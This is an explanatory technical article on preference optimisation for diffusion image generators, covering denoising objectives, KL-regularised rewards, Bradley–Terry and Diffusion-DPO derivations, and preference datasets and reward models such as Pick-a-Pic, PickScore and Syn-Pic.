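# Preference optimisation for diffusion models, with pairwise and listwise losses

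## What diffusion models learn and what preference training changes

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images, video, sound or molecular structures by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Its developers first train it to imitate a large collection of existing data. Preference optimisation is a further round of training that shifts the model towards the outputs people choose when they compare several. A model trained only to imitate may produce a technically sound picture that misses part of a complicated request or lacks the look the user wanted, as Liu, Shao and colleagues observe in *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024). The developers of Stable Diffusion 3, a text-to-image model from 2024, included a round of preference training for their large base models.

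### Learning to predict noise

Take a clean image x_0 and the text that describes it, the prompt c. The training program draws a random timestep t, which says how much noise the image will carry, and a noise image ε of the same size, whose entries come independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. It then mixes the two:

x_t = α_t x_0 + σ_t ε

A fixed schedule supplies the weights α_t and σ_t. At the lowest timesteps α_t is close to 1 and σ_t close to 0, so the image is almost clean; at the highest, almost nothing but noise remains. In the classic schedule the squares of the weights add up to 1, so a timestep with α_t = 0.8 has σ_t = 0.6. The network receives x_t, t and c and outputs a guess at the noise, ε_θ(x_t, t, c), where θ stands for the network's weights. Training lowers the squared distance between the guess and the truth:

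‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²

This is the denoising error. The usual training objective is its average over images, timesteps and noise samples, and most preference losses for diffusion models reuse the denoising error.

The network cannot recover the noise exactly, because many combinations of image and noise give the same x_t. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best possible guess is the average of all the noise that could have produced x_t. The corresponding guess at the clean image is also an average, so it is blurry at high noise, where very different images could have produced the same x_t.

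That is why generation takes many steps. The sampler starts from pure noise, uses the network to predict the noise, removes part of it, usually adds back a little fresh noise, and repeats at the next lower timestep. Early steps settle the composition, and later steps fill in the detail. The original procedure needs about 1,000 steps, while later samplers often use 50 or fewer. Most text-to-image models run this process on a compressed version of the image, which a separate decoder then turns into pixels.

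Samplers also commonly use classifier-free guidance. During training the program blanks out the prompt in, typically, a tenth of the examples, so that one network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without one (∅). Each sampling step then computes both predictions and exaggerates the difference between them:

ε_guided = ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅) + ω [ε_θ(x_t, t, c) − ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅)]

With ω = 1 this is the ordinary prediction for the prompt. A larger ω gives pictures that match the prompt more closely but are more alike. Guidance doesn't change the network's weights. It only strengthens the match with the prompt, and people can still reject a picture that matches its prompt well.

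Many newer image generators, such as Ideogram 4, are flow-matching models. Ideogram 4 has 9.3 billion parameters and is one of the two base models in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026). Flow matching usually mixes image and noise along a straight line, x_t = (1 − t) x_0 + t ε with t between 0 and 1, and the network predicts the velocity ε − x_0, the direction from the image to the noise. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) treats diffusion and flow matching as two formulations of one process, with different noise schedules. The noise equals x_t plus (1 − t) times the velocity, so the squared error in the noise is (1 − t)² times the squared error in the velocity. A loss written in terms of denoising errors therefore also applies to flow matching, with a different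 weight on each timestep.

### The missing likelihood

The probability a language model gives a finished text is easy to compute, because it is the product of the probabilities of the successive words. It is much harder to compute the probability of an image under a diffusion model, because countless denoising paths can lead to the same image and the probability is an integral over all of them. One can instead treat sampling as a deterministic flow and track how much that flow stretches or squeezes space on the way from noise to image, but this takes far too much computation to repeat at every training step. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) write in *ImageReward* that they could not simply copy the reinforcement learning that worked for language models to train image generators on human preferences, because this likelihood was missing.

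Two quantities can substitute for the exact likelihood of an image. The first is the probability of a single denoising step, which is easy to compute exactly because the step is a draw from a normal distribution with a known mean and variance. The second is a weighted sum of denoising errors over the timesteps, which is, up to small terms, an upper bound on the image's negative log-likelihood. A lower sum suggests that the model assigns the image a higher likelihood, but the gap between the bound and the negative log-likelihood can change during training, so a change in the sum may not reflect an equal change in the log-likelihood.

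### Reward, and a penalty for drifting

Suppose that a number r(c, x), the reward, says how good image x is for prompt c. Preference training starts from a frozen copy of the pretrained model, the reference model p_ref, and looks for a model p that achieves

the maximum of E[r(c, x)] − β KL(p ‖ p_ref)

where E is the average over images that p generates. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(p/p_ref) over those same images. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part, and the penalty strength β sets the price of each unit. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for paying that price, both from work on language models. A learned reward is accurate only near the kind of output on which its developers trained it, and without a penalty the model may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

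The best p has a closed form. For one prompt, both terms fit under a single average:

E[r − β log(p/p_ref)] = −β E[log(p / (p_ref exp(r/β)))]

The product p_ref exp(r/β) is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to 1. Dividing it by its sum over all possible images, Z(c), repairs that. Call the result p*. The objective now reads −β KL(p ‖ p*) + β log Z(c). Its second term does not depend on p, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum lies where p equals p*:

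p*(x | c) = p_ref(x | c) exp(r(c, x)/β) / Z(c)

Ideal preference training, then, reweights the images the reference model already produces. For example, the reference model might respond to a prompt with a dull picture 90% of the time, with reward 0, and a striking one 10% of the time, with reward 1. The optimal model produces the striking picture 23% of the time at β = 1 and 86% of the time at β = 0.25, and at β = 0.1 it almost never produces the dull one. A small β therefore raises the average reward but reduces variety. It also makes the model more sensitive to errors in the reward, since an image that scores well by mistake gets the same exponential boost as a good one.

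Taking logarithms turns the formula round:

r(c, x) = β log(p*(x | c) / p_ref(x | c)) + β log Z(c)

So an image's reward can be recovered, up to a constant for each prompt, from how much more likely the image is under the optimal model than under the reference model. In the example with β = 1, the log-ratio is 0.84 for the striking picture and −0.16 for the dull one, and adding log Z(c) = 0.16 to each gives back the rewards of 1 and 0. Z(c) can't be computed for a real model because it sums over every possible image, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two images for the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that rewards which differ only by a function of the prompt lead to the same preferences and the same optimal model. Comparing images for the same prompt therefore cannot show whether one prompt's images are better than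 another's.

### From choices to rewards

People do not hand out rewards on a consistent scale, but they can say which of two images they prefer. The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, connects the two. It assumes that the probability of preferring image A to image B is the logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), with σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u))

Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose image A over image B with probability σ(r_A − r_B), where r is an image's reward and σ is the logistic function (unrelated to the noise weight σ_t). If A has reward 2 and B has reward 1, people choose A 73% of the time. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 12 and 11 also give 73%. A difference of 3 gives 95%, and equal rewards give 50%. Training on recorded choices adjusts the rewards to lower the loss −log σ(r_winner − r_loser). When the rewards differ by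 1, this loss is 0.31 if the person chose the image with the higher reward and 1.31 if they chose the other. At that difference, about one choice in four should go to the lower-reward image, so such a choice need not be a mistake. The Plackett–Luce model extends the same assumption to rankings of more than two images.

### Three routes to the same goal

The most direct method trains the model on a fixed dataset of preferences. Rafailov and colleagues replaced the rewards in the Bradley–Terry loss with the log-ratios from the formula above. Z(c) cancels, leaving a loss that depends only on the trained model, the reference model and the recorded choices, so training needs neither a separate reward model nor newly generated text. In November 2023, Bram Wallace and colleagues adapted the method to diffusion models as Diffusion-DPO, which uses denoising errors in place of the missing likelihoods.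 *Lens* (2026), a paper on efficient training of image generators, describes losses of this family as relatively simple and stable compared with reinforcement learning. Their weakness is that the dataset stays the same as the model changes, so it contains no preferences about the images the model has since learned to make.

Reinforcement learning trains on fresh samples instead. The model generates images, a reward function scores them, and a policy-gradient update makes the denoising steps that led to high scores more probable. Ying Fan and Kangwook Lee had applied such updates to diffusion models earlier in 2023, to make samples resemble the training data more closely. In May, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to arbitrary rewards with a method called DDPO. It needs only the score, so the reward can be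 a black box. One reward they used was the image's file size after JPEG compression. DDPO did clearly better than a simpler method that keeps the ordinary denoising loss and gives high-reward images more weight, even when the weighting ran for several rounds. They explain that reward weighting is sound for an exact log-likelihood, but the denoising loss only bounds one. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models*, add that selecting a fixed model's best samples works only if the model already produces good ones often enough, whereas reinforcement learning keeps updating the model that generates them.

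Each denoising step in a diffusion model is a smooth function of the one before, so gradients can pass back through the sampler, whereas a language model picks discrete words. *LeapAlign* (2026) starts from this contrast. If the reward is a differentiable network too, the chain rule can be applied from an image's score back through the decoder and the denoising steps. This gives a gradient, which shows how a small change in any of the generator's weights would alter the score, and training uses it to update the weights. Xu and colleagues published an early version, ReFL, in April 2023. They had scored the predicted clean image at each of 40 sampling steps and found that good and bad generations were generally distinguishable only after step 30. ReFL therefore runs the sampler without gradients to a random step between 30 and 40, predicts the clean image directly from that step, and sends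 the gradient back through that step alone.

In September 2023, Clark, Vicol and colleagues, in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, backpropagated through all 50 steps of their sampler. This raised two problems that still shape the field. First, backpropagation needs the network's intermediate values from every step, which take up too much memory, so they stored only each step's input and recomputed the rest. Second, the chain rule multiplies one matrix per step, so the gradient can grow rapidly. If each of 50 steps enlarged it by 10%, the whole chain would enlarge it 117-fold. Backpropagating through fewer steps helped with both problems, and using only the final step gave the most reward for the computation. Xu and colleagues had earlier found that training on the last step alone was very unstable and gave bad results. Clark and colleagues trained a small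 set of added weights and left the original network frozen, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Their method raised an automatic aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO. With longer training, however, the model repeatedly produced nearly the same high-scoring picture. We would expect this from the formula for p*, because their objective contains the reward but no KL term. This is equivalent to setting β = 0, where the optimum puts all its probability on whatever scores highest.

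Work from 2026 mostly looks for gradients that are steadier and need fewer computing resources. Wang and colleagues run the sampler once without gradients, store the result, and recompute only a few chosen steps. Memory use then grows with the number of chosen steps, and the gradient passes through at most one of the troublesome matrices. *Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows that many methods of backpropagation and reinforcement learning train the network towards the same target, the reweighted distribution p*, and differ mainly in how they estimate the direction. Estimates from reward gradients vary little from sample to sample but are badly biased at high noise, where the reward model often scores a blurred estimate of the final image, whereas estimates from reward scores alone are unbiased but vary more as the image becomes cleaner.

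Backpropagation also requires the reward to have a gradient. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that a reward without one, such as the output of a physical simulation, must be replaced by a learned approximation, even when the original is perfectly accurate. A person's choice between two pictures has no gradient either, so applying this method to human preferences always requires a reward model.

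## Collecting preferences and turning them into pairs or lists

Training a model on human preferences requires a record of which images people chose. For text-to-image models, this is usually Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset that Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built by logging how people used a web application for generating images.

### Recording human choices

Pick-a-Pic collects preferences through an application where the user types a prompt, sees two generated images, and picks one or declares a tie. After a pick, the application replaces the rejected image with a new one and asks again, until the user changes the prompt. Kirstain and colleagues also tested a version with four images and one with two images but no ties. Both engaged users less and produced less agreement between raters than the version they chose. The dataset therefore stores pairs, and anyone who wants ranked lists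 has to reconstruct them.

The users were unpaid and came from Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. Kirstain and colleagues regard this as the dataset's main strength, because the person who wrote a prompt knows what they hoped to see, whereas a paid annotator has to guess. To limit abuse, they required a Gmail or Discord login and banned people who judged implausibly fast. The images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, variants of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, with varying strengths of classifier-free guidance. In many cases, users were therefore also choosing between generators or settings. For example, they usually preferred Dreamlike Photoreal to Stable Diffusion 2.1, and a guidance scale of 9 to one of 3.

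By the time of the 2023 paper, 6,394 users had made 968,965 choices. Most later work trains on a second version of the dataset. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) reports 959,040 pairs in its training set and 1,029,802 distinct combinations of prompt and image. *FestDPO* (2026) reports 851,293 pairs over 58,960 prompts. The smaller count most likely excludes ties, which would then make up about 11% of the pairs.

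Karthik, Coskun and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation*, put the cost of Pick-a-Pic v2 at nearly $50,000, which is what its 959,000 labels would have cost at a standard rate of five cents each. A team paying annotators to label a new dataset of this size would face a similar bill. It might well want a new dataset, because the images date quickly. The images in Pick-a-Pic v2 are 512 pixels wide, and by 2024 most new generators produced images twice as wide.

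HPDv2, the dataset used to train the HPSv2 reward model, contains about 798,000 choices on 434,000 pairs, including some real images. The developers of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium used 3 million human preferences. Open Image Preferences is much smaller, with 7,459 human-labelled pairs, but its images come from the newer generators FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

*Seeing Through Preferences* (Bansal, Srivastava and Karande, 2026) tested whether a dataset's size or recency matters more. The study trained the same models with the same losses on HPDv2, Pick-a-Pic v2 and Open Image Preferences, then measured how often automatic scores favoured the trained model over the original, where 50% means no change. With Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the averages were 53.5% for HPDv2, 52.0% for Pick-a-Pic v2 and 50.1% for Open Image Preferences. With DSPO, another pairwise loss, the ranking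 reversed, with averages of 61.2%, 63.4% and 65.6% respectively. On SDXL, Open Image Preferences, the smallest dataset, came last with both losses. No dataset was best throughout. Changing the loss affected the results more than changing the dataset on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but not on SDXL.

### Fitting a reward model to the choices

A reward model generalises from recorded choices to images nobody has judged. PickScore, which Kirstain and colleagues trained on Pick-a-Pic, starts from CLIP, a pair of networks that convert a text and an image into vectors that align when the two match. The reward is the inner product of the two vectors, scaled by a learned constant T:

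r(c, x) = T · E_text(c) · E_image(x)

The Bradley–Terry model turns the difference in reward between two images into a predicted probability that the user prefers the first. Training lowers the KL divergence between the recorded preference and the predicted one. The recorded preference is (1, 0) if the user picked the first image, (0, 1) if they picked the second and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. When the user picked an image, this is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. For a tie, the loss is 0 when the rewards are equal and 0.12 when they differ by 1, so ties also carry information. Kirstain and colleagues weighted each pair in inverse proportion to the number of pairs with the same prompt, to stop a few popular prompts from dominating. Training took less than an hour on eight GPUs.

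ImageReward and the HPS models are trained in the same general way on other data. Newer evaluators use vision-language models, which take in images and text together. VQAScore, for instance, is the probability such a model assigns to the prompt fitting the image. One can also ask a vision-language model directly which of several images is best.

In 2023, reward models were tested on how well they predicted users' choices in held-out Pick-a-Pic data. PickScore reached 70.5% accuracy, the first HPS model 66.7%, ImageReward 61.1% and unmodified CLIP 60.8%. Human experts, who were friends and colleagues of the researchers, reached 68.0%. A prediction earned half a point if either it or the user's answer, but not both, was a tie, which put random guessing at 56.8%. All these results lie within 14 points of chance. PickScore had the advantage of training on choices from the same application as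 the test. The right answer was whatever the user who wrote the prompt had picked, and the experts did not know what that user had in mind, so PickScore's higher score does not show that it judges images better than they do. Kirstain and colleagues also noticed that PickScore sometimes scored a prettier image above one that was more faithful to the prompt.

PickScore agrees with people much more closely when results are averaged over many images. In a comparison of nine models on 100 captions, the models' win rates under PickScore had a correlation of 0.917 with their win rates among human judges. A reward model can therefore be fairly reliable about which generator is better and still mislabel a large share of the individual pairs that preference training uses.

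Bansal and colleagues had three people and a current vision-language judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, rank images from three versions of each of two generators, using three sets of prompts. In all six comparisons, the version people most often ranked first was also the one the judge most often ranked first. But people chose that version 49% to 78% of the time, and the judge only 45% to 55%. They also disagreed about the order of the other two versions in three of the six comparisons. People saw 100 prompts per set and the judge 500, which may explain some of the difference.

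### Labels without people

A reward model that can predict choices can also label new images. Karthik and colleagues used this to build Syn-Pic, a dataset with no new human labels. They took 58,000 prompts from Pick-a-Pic v2 and generated one image per prompt with each of SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, PixArt-Σ and Stable Cascade. They then scored every image with five reward models (HPSv2.1, MPS, PickScore, VQAScore and ImageReward).

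These scores lie on different scales, so one cannot simply average them. Karthik and colleagues counted wins instead. Within each reward model, every image meets the three others, which makes 15 comparisons per image over the five models. An image's final score φ is the share it wins:

φ = wins / (5 × 3)

An image with 12 wins gets φ = 0.8, and sorting by φ gives the ranked list. With a single reward model and no ties, the four images would always get 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, however close their original scores were. With five reward models, a large gap in φ shows that the models agree about the order, not that one image is much better than another.

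Generating the images cost about $186 and labelling them less than $20. The total of about $200 is far below $48,000, but it excludes the cost of collecting the human choices that developers used to build the reward models.

To see how much the labels matter, Karthik and colleagues trained SDXL with Diffusion-DPO on several versions of the data and tested the resulting models on DPG-Bench, a set of long, detailed prompts. A question-answering model checks how many of the prompt's details appear in each image, which gives the prompt score in the table. Another model rates visual quality from 0 to 1.

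| Training data | Prompt score | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|
| None (original SDXL) | 74.65 | 0.72 |
| Random labels | 75.66 | 0.74 |
| Pick-a-Pic v2 | 76.74 | 0.74 |
| Syn-Pic, HPSv2.1 labels | 78.04 | 0.83 |
| Syn-Pic, five reward models | 78.84 | 0.81 |

Pick-a-Pic v2 scores 2.1 points below the full Syn-Pic, but this doesn't show that reward models label better than people, because the two datasets differ in their images as well as their labels. Pick-a-Pic's images come from older generators at a lower resolution, and Karthik and colleagues take the result as a sign that image quality matters. A test of the labels alone would need human choices on the Syn-Pic images.

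Training on random labels gained 1.01 points over the original SDXL. This gain cannot reflect anybody's preferences, because when each image in a pair is equally likely to count as the winner, the average loss is lowest if the model treats both alike, as it did before training. The gain may come from fine-tuning itself or from chance variation. It is larger than the 0.80 points gained by moving from one reward model to five, which also slightly lowered visual quality. Replacing random labels with HPSv2.1 labels added 2.38 points, which is better evidence that the labels carry useful information.

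Karthik and colleagues also built a version of the dataset from SDXL images alone, varying only the starting noise. Training on this version with their ranking loss gave scores of 78.40 for prompt following and 0.74 for visual quality, compared with 79.26 and 0.81 when the dataset included images from all four generators. The model's own images were therefore enough for most of the gain in prompt following, but the gain in visual quality depended largely on images from other generators.

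### Merging pairs into lists

Syn-Pic's lists are complete by design. Pick-a-Pic stores only pairs, but many of them share a prompt, with about 17 images per prompt on average. *Towards Better Optimization For Listwise Preference in Diffusion Models* (Bai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines the feedback on each prompt into a ranked list.

Stored pairs don't always determine a full ranking. Suppose a user sees images A and B and picks A. Image C then replaces B, and the user picks C. Image D then replaces A, and the user picks C again. The stored pairs are A over B, C over A, and C over D. If the user's preferences are transitive, C also beats B and ranks first. But D was compared only with C, so it could rank anywhere below C.

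Such gaps arise because the interface brings in one new image each round, so 17 images take only 16 of 136 possible comparisons. Pick-a-Pic v2 has about 71,000 more images than pairs, which fits this pattern and suggests roughly 71,000 unbroken sessions over 59,000 prompts. Most of the lists therefore probably each record one person's choices.

A cautious solution is to train only on the comparisons users made and those that follow by transitivity. Ranking the images by their share of wins also orders the pairs users didn't compare, but it can be unfair. In the example, it would put D below A only because D was compared with the strongest image. Fitting Bradley–Terry rewards to one prompt's choices also needs a further constraint. Because each pair has only one result, the loss keeps falling as the rewards move further apart, and no finite rewards minimise it.

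Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, avoid the problem by rescoring. They collect all the images for each prompt, score each one with PickScore, and train on lists of 2 to 30 images for Stable Diffusion 1.5, or up to 10 for SDXL to save memory. The scores rank every image and also give the gaps between them. However, PickScore's predictions replace the users' own choices, so the lists are synthetic even though they look human-labelled.

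To test how much errors in the scores matter, Wang and colleagues added random noise to them before training Stable Diffusion 1.5. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 left 84% of the original gain in PickScore, and a standard deviation of 1 left 69%. This is reassuring about random errors, which tend to cancel over many images, but a consistent bias, such as PickScore's occasional overrating of pretty but inaccurate images, would not cancel.

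Ties are a problem for any loss that expects a strict order. *LiPO* (2024), a paper on language models, argues that losses based only on rank force an order on items even though tied labels are common. These losses also treat a list with scores of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 exactly like one with 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. With a pairwise loss, one can skip tied pairs. With a list, one can leave the tied images unordered among themselves, or break the tie at random each time the list is used in training, so that no tied image is favoured on average.

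A cycle occurs when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Cycles cannot occur within an unbroken Pick-a-Pic session, because every comparison involves a new image, but they can when several people or an automatic judge compare the same images repeatedly. *Voting with the Graph* (2025), which deals with preferences from AI judges, draws an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison and no arrow for a tie. Suppose the true order of four images is A, B, C, D and the judge gets only one comparison wrong, preferring D to A. The wrong arrow then belongs to all three cycles in the graph, and no correct arrow belongs to more than two. Arrows that belong to many cycles are therefore the most likely to be wrong.

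Finding the order that contradicts the fewest arrows is slow for large graphs, so the method builds an order greedily. It puts images with no losses at the front and images with no wins at the back. When neither kind remains, it takes the image whose wins exceed its losses by the most, and repeats.

However, a cycle in human data need not contain an error. If three people rank the images A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, each person is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Any single list therefore contradicts the majority on at least one pair.

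### Which pairs to keep

Once a prompt has several scored images, one can also choose which pairs to train on. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization*, generated four images per prompt from different starting noise and scored them with ImageReward. They then trained with Diffusion-DPO on all six pairs, on only the pair with the largest difference in reward, or on only the pair with the smallest. Training on the largest differences was fastest and gave the best final result. Training on the smallest differences was slow, and using all pairs fell in between.

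Chen and colleagues give the example of four images that score 0.9, 0.1, 0.07 and 0.05. A pairwise loss uses the same kind of label for the first two images, where the winner is clear, as for the last two, where the difference may be noise. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a difference of 0.02 means that human labellers would choose the higher-scoring image only 50.5% of the time.

But the test varies the quality of the winning image as well as the difference in reward. The pair with the largest difference always contains the best image of the four, while the pair with the smallest may contain two poor ones. In the example, the pair with the smallest difference would train the model to prefer an image with a score of 0.07. Part of the advantage of the largest-difference pair may therefore come from its better winner. A test that kept the winner fixed would separate the two effects.

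Bansal and colleagues come closer to such a test. They keep the human-preferred image as the winner and create losers by distorting copies of it with blur, noise, warping and similar operations. They discard copies whose scores are too close to the original's, which made it more likely that the original was the better image in each remaining pair. Of the three minimum score gaps they tried, the middle one worked best, so a larger gap is not always better. When they made the losers with AugMix, a milder set of distortions, the copies often remained very similar to the winner. After Diffusion-DPO training on these pairs, SDXL won only 20% of comparisons with the original model.

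In one cited study, a carefully selected 5% of a preference dataset gave better results than the whole dataset. Discarding pairs can therefore also improve the data, and it costs much less than collecting more.

### When people disagree

Some choices are inconsistent because people click carelessly, and others because people want different things. Fitting a single reward does not distinguish the two causes. Suppose 70% of users always prefer a painted look and 30% always prefer a photographic one. The Bradley–Terry fit gives the painted look an advantage of log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, the same as if every user chose it 70% of the time. If the reference model produces both looks equally often, the optimal model at β = 0.25 will produce the painted look 97% of the time and the photographic look only 3% of the time, even though 30% of users prefer it.

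Lingfan Zhang and colleagues' *When Preferences Diverge* (2025) treats minority labels mainly as a problem for training. Its version of Diffusion-DPO estimates which labels go against the majority and gives them less weight. This helps if those labels are mistakes, but if they reflect a real difference in taste, it makes the model fit the minority's preferences even less well.

The alternative is to keep track of whose preference each label records. Pick-a-Pic makes this possible because it stores an anonymous identifier for each user. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits a separate reward for each of the 631 users with the most pairs and tests it on 50 held-out choices by that user. Most users have made far fewer choices, so this approach needs a way to infer a new user's taste from only a few.

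Meihua Dang and colleagues adapted Diffusion-DPO to individual users in 2025. Each training pair includes a user embedding, a vector representing the user's characteristics, which both the model being trained and the reference model receive along with the prompt. The form of the loss is unchanged, but the same two images can now have opposite labels for different users without contradiction.

Such reversals matter for safety. A medical teacher may need anatomical pictures that a parent would want a system to block. To address this problem, Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, built Sage, a dataset with 44,100 pairs and 1,000 simulated users. They gave each user an age, gender, religion and state of health, and had the language model GPT-4.1-mini infer which kinds of sensitive content that person would accept. Each pair contains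 a harmful image and a safer version. For a harmful prompt, the safer image wins if the user would ban that kind of content, and the harmful one wins if the user would allow it. For a harmless prompt, the safer image always wins. Lei and colleagues exclude illegal content, political content and infringements of intellectual property from the personalised training because they think these need the same limits for everyone.

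The next step was to train a small add-on to SDXL that takes in the user embedding. On the Sage prompts, the rate of inappropriate images, measured automatically, was 0.58 for the original SDXL. With the add-on, it was 0.10 for a very restrictive user and 0.39 for a very permissive one. For users absent from training, 65% of the images respected the user's limits, against 54% for the best method that put those limits into the prompt.

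GPT-4.1-mini made these last judgements and also invented the users' preferences, so the test partly measures agreement with its own assumptions. Human experts agreed well with its judgements, but none of the limits tested belonged to a real user. In Lei and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a list of banned and allowed categories alone raised the share of acceptable images from 22% to 51%, a personal profile alone raised it to 38%, and the two together raised it to 64%. They also warn that inferring preferences from religion or health risks stereotyping, and recommend that real systems let people set their limits explicitly.

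## Computing the pairwise loss

Diffusion-DPO assigns each preference pair a loss that depends only on how well the trained model and the reference model denoise the two images. The derivation from the Bradley–Terry model uses some exact algebra, one change of objective and several approximations, and many later preference losses for diffusion models inherit all of these.

### From a choice to a log-ratio

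Take a prompt c with a winner x_w and a loser x_l, and write each reward in the Bradley–Terry model as β log(p*/p_ref) + β log Z(c). The second term depends only on the prompt and cancels:

P(x_w preferred to x_l) = σ(β log[p*(x_w | c) / p_ref(x_w | c)] − β log[p*(x_l | c) / p_ref(x_l | c)])

This step is exact. Nobody knows p*, so training puts the model p_θ in its place and adjusts the weights θ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for one pair is then

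L = −log σ(β log[p_θ(x_w | c) / p_ref(x_w | c)] − β log[p_θ(x_l | c) / p_ref(x_l | c)])

Writing the reward as a log-ratio does not limit which preferences the model can learn. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward equals some model's log-ratio, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. The formula also works with pairs that the reference model did not generate, but they prefer to use the model that generated the pairs as the reference. If that model is unavailable, they first fine-tune a model on the winners and use the result, which brings the reference closer to the data.

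For a language model the derivation ends here. For a diffusion model, the four likelihoods take too much computation.

### Rewarding the whole denoising path

The probability of a complete denoising path, from pure noise x_T through every intermediate image to x_0, is much easier to compute. Write x_{0:T} for such a path. Its probability is a product over single steps:

p_θ(x_{0:T} | c) = p(x_T) · p_θ(x_{T−1} | x_T, c) · … · p_θ(x_0 | x_1, c)

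Wallace and colleagues therefore gave a reward R(c, x_{0:T}) to the whole path. An image's reward is the average of R over the paths by which the model could have reached that image. The KL penalty now compares two distributions over paths. The algebra that gave the optimal model works for paths just as it did for images, so R equals β times the log-ratio of the path's probabilities plus a constant for the prompt, and that constant cancels again. With

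D(x_{0:T}) = log[p_θ(x_{0:T} | c) / p_ref(x_{0:T} | c)]

the loss becomes

L = −log σ(β E[D(winner's path) − D(loser's path)])

where E averages over the paths that p_θ could have taken to the two recorded images.

Moving the penalty from images to paths changes the objective. The new penalty also counts differences in the paths by which two models produce the same images, so it is never smaller than the penalty on images alone. If R depends only on the final image, however, the ideal distribution's images still follow p*, because it reweights the reference model's paths only according to where they end.

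The path loss is still impractical, for reasons given by Lai and colleagues. The sampler runs from noise to an image that isn't chosen in advance, and there is generally no formula for the paths that end at a given image. The weights θ also determine both the paths and the log-ratio D, so an exact gradient would have to account for both, and estimates of it would vary widely. Even if the paths were known, computing D would require a probability from each model at each of hundreds or thousands of steps, for both images.

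### Substituting the forward process

Diffusion-DPO gets its paths by adding noise to the recorded images. It replaces the model's own distribution over paths, p_θ(x_{1:T} | x_0, c), with the forward process q, which supplies the noisy images in ordinary diffusion training. This is the main approximation in the derivation, and it may raise or lower the loss.

If a model had learned the data perfectly and took very small steps, its generation paths, traced back from an image, would have the same distribution as the forward process. Real models only approximate this, and preference training deliberately moves them away from the data they learned to imitate. In *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision*, Kim, Lyu and colleagues (2025) object that the noise targets depend on the finished images and so give only approximate guidance about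 the steps the model takes during generation.

One can write down what the substitution computes. Let G be the gap between an image's log-likelihood and the lower bound that the denoising errors provide. Averaged over forward paths, the log-ratio is

E_q[D] = log[p_θ(x_0 | c) / p_ref(x_0 | c)] − (G_θ − G_ref)

The result is therefore the image's true log-ratio minus any growth in the gap. At the start of training the two models are identical, so this error is zero. *FlowCPO* (Han, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes Diffusion-DPO as using the bound as a proxy for the likelihood.

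Experiments with more faithful paths suggest that the substitution worsens results, but the size of the effect varies. *Inversion-DPO* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces each image back to noise by running a deterministic sampler in reverse. With one random timestep per pair for both methods, switching from Diffusion-DPO to Inversion-DPO raised SDXL's PickScore only from 0.227 to 0.228 and its aesthetic score from 6.05 to 6.11. Neither score changed on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Ten participants preferred Inversion-DPO's images in 73% of comparisons with Diffusion-DPO's, but the method also changes the form of the loss, so the paths may not explain that preference.

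In *Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) generate their own pairs and store each image's starting noise. Using the stored noise instead of fresh noise raised the FLUX.1-dev generator's HPSv2.1 score from 30.84 to 31.08. Their full method, which also varies β, reached 31.71. Pick-a-Pic does not include the starting noise for its pairs, so this approach requires generating new images.

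Kim and colleagues found a larger difference. They replaced the noise targets with the predictions of a preferred and a dispreferred model, and tested the result on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether the requested objects appear in the right number, colour and position. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.425 before training, 0.484 after Diffusion-DPO and 0.505 after their method, which used the same pairs. But the original model made their dispreferred predictions from a damaged version of the prompt, which gives more information than a label on two images and may account for part of the gain.

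### One timestep in place of the whole path

The logarithm of a product is a sum, so D splits into one term per denoising step. Both models start from the same distribution of pure noise, and the first factor drops out:

D(x_{0:T}) = d_1 + d_2 + … + d_T, with d_t = log[p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) / p_ref(x_{t−1} | x_t, c)]

A sum of T terms is T times their average, so one can also write it as T times the expected value of d_t for a timestep drawn at random. Both statements are exact. The loss now contains an average over timesteps inside −log σ:

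L = −log σ(βT E[d_t(winner) − d_t(loser)])

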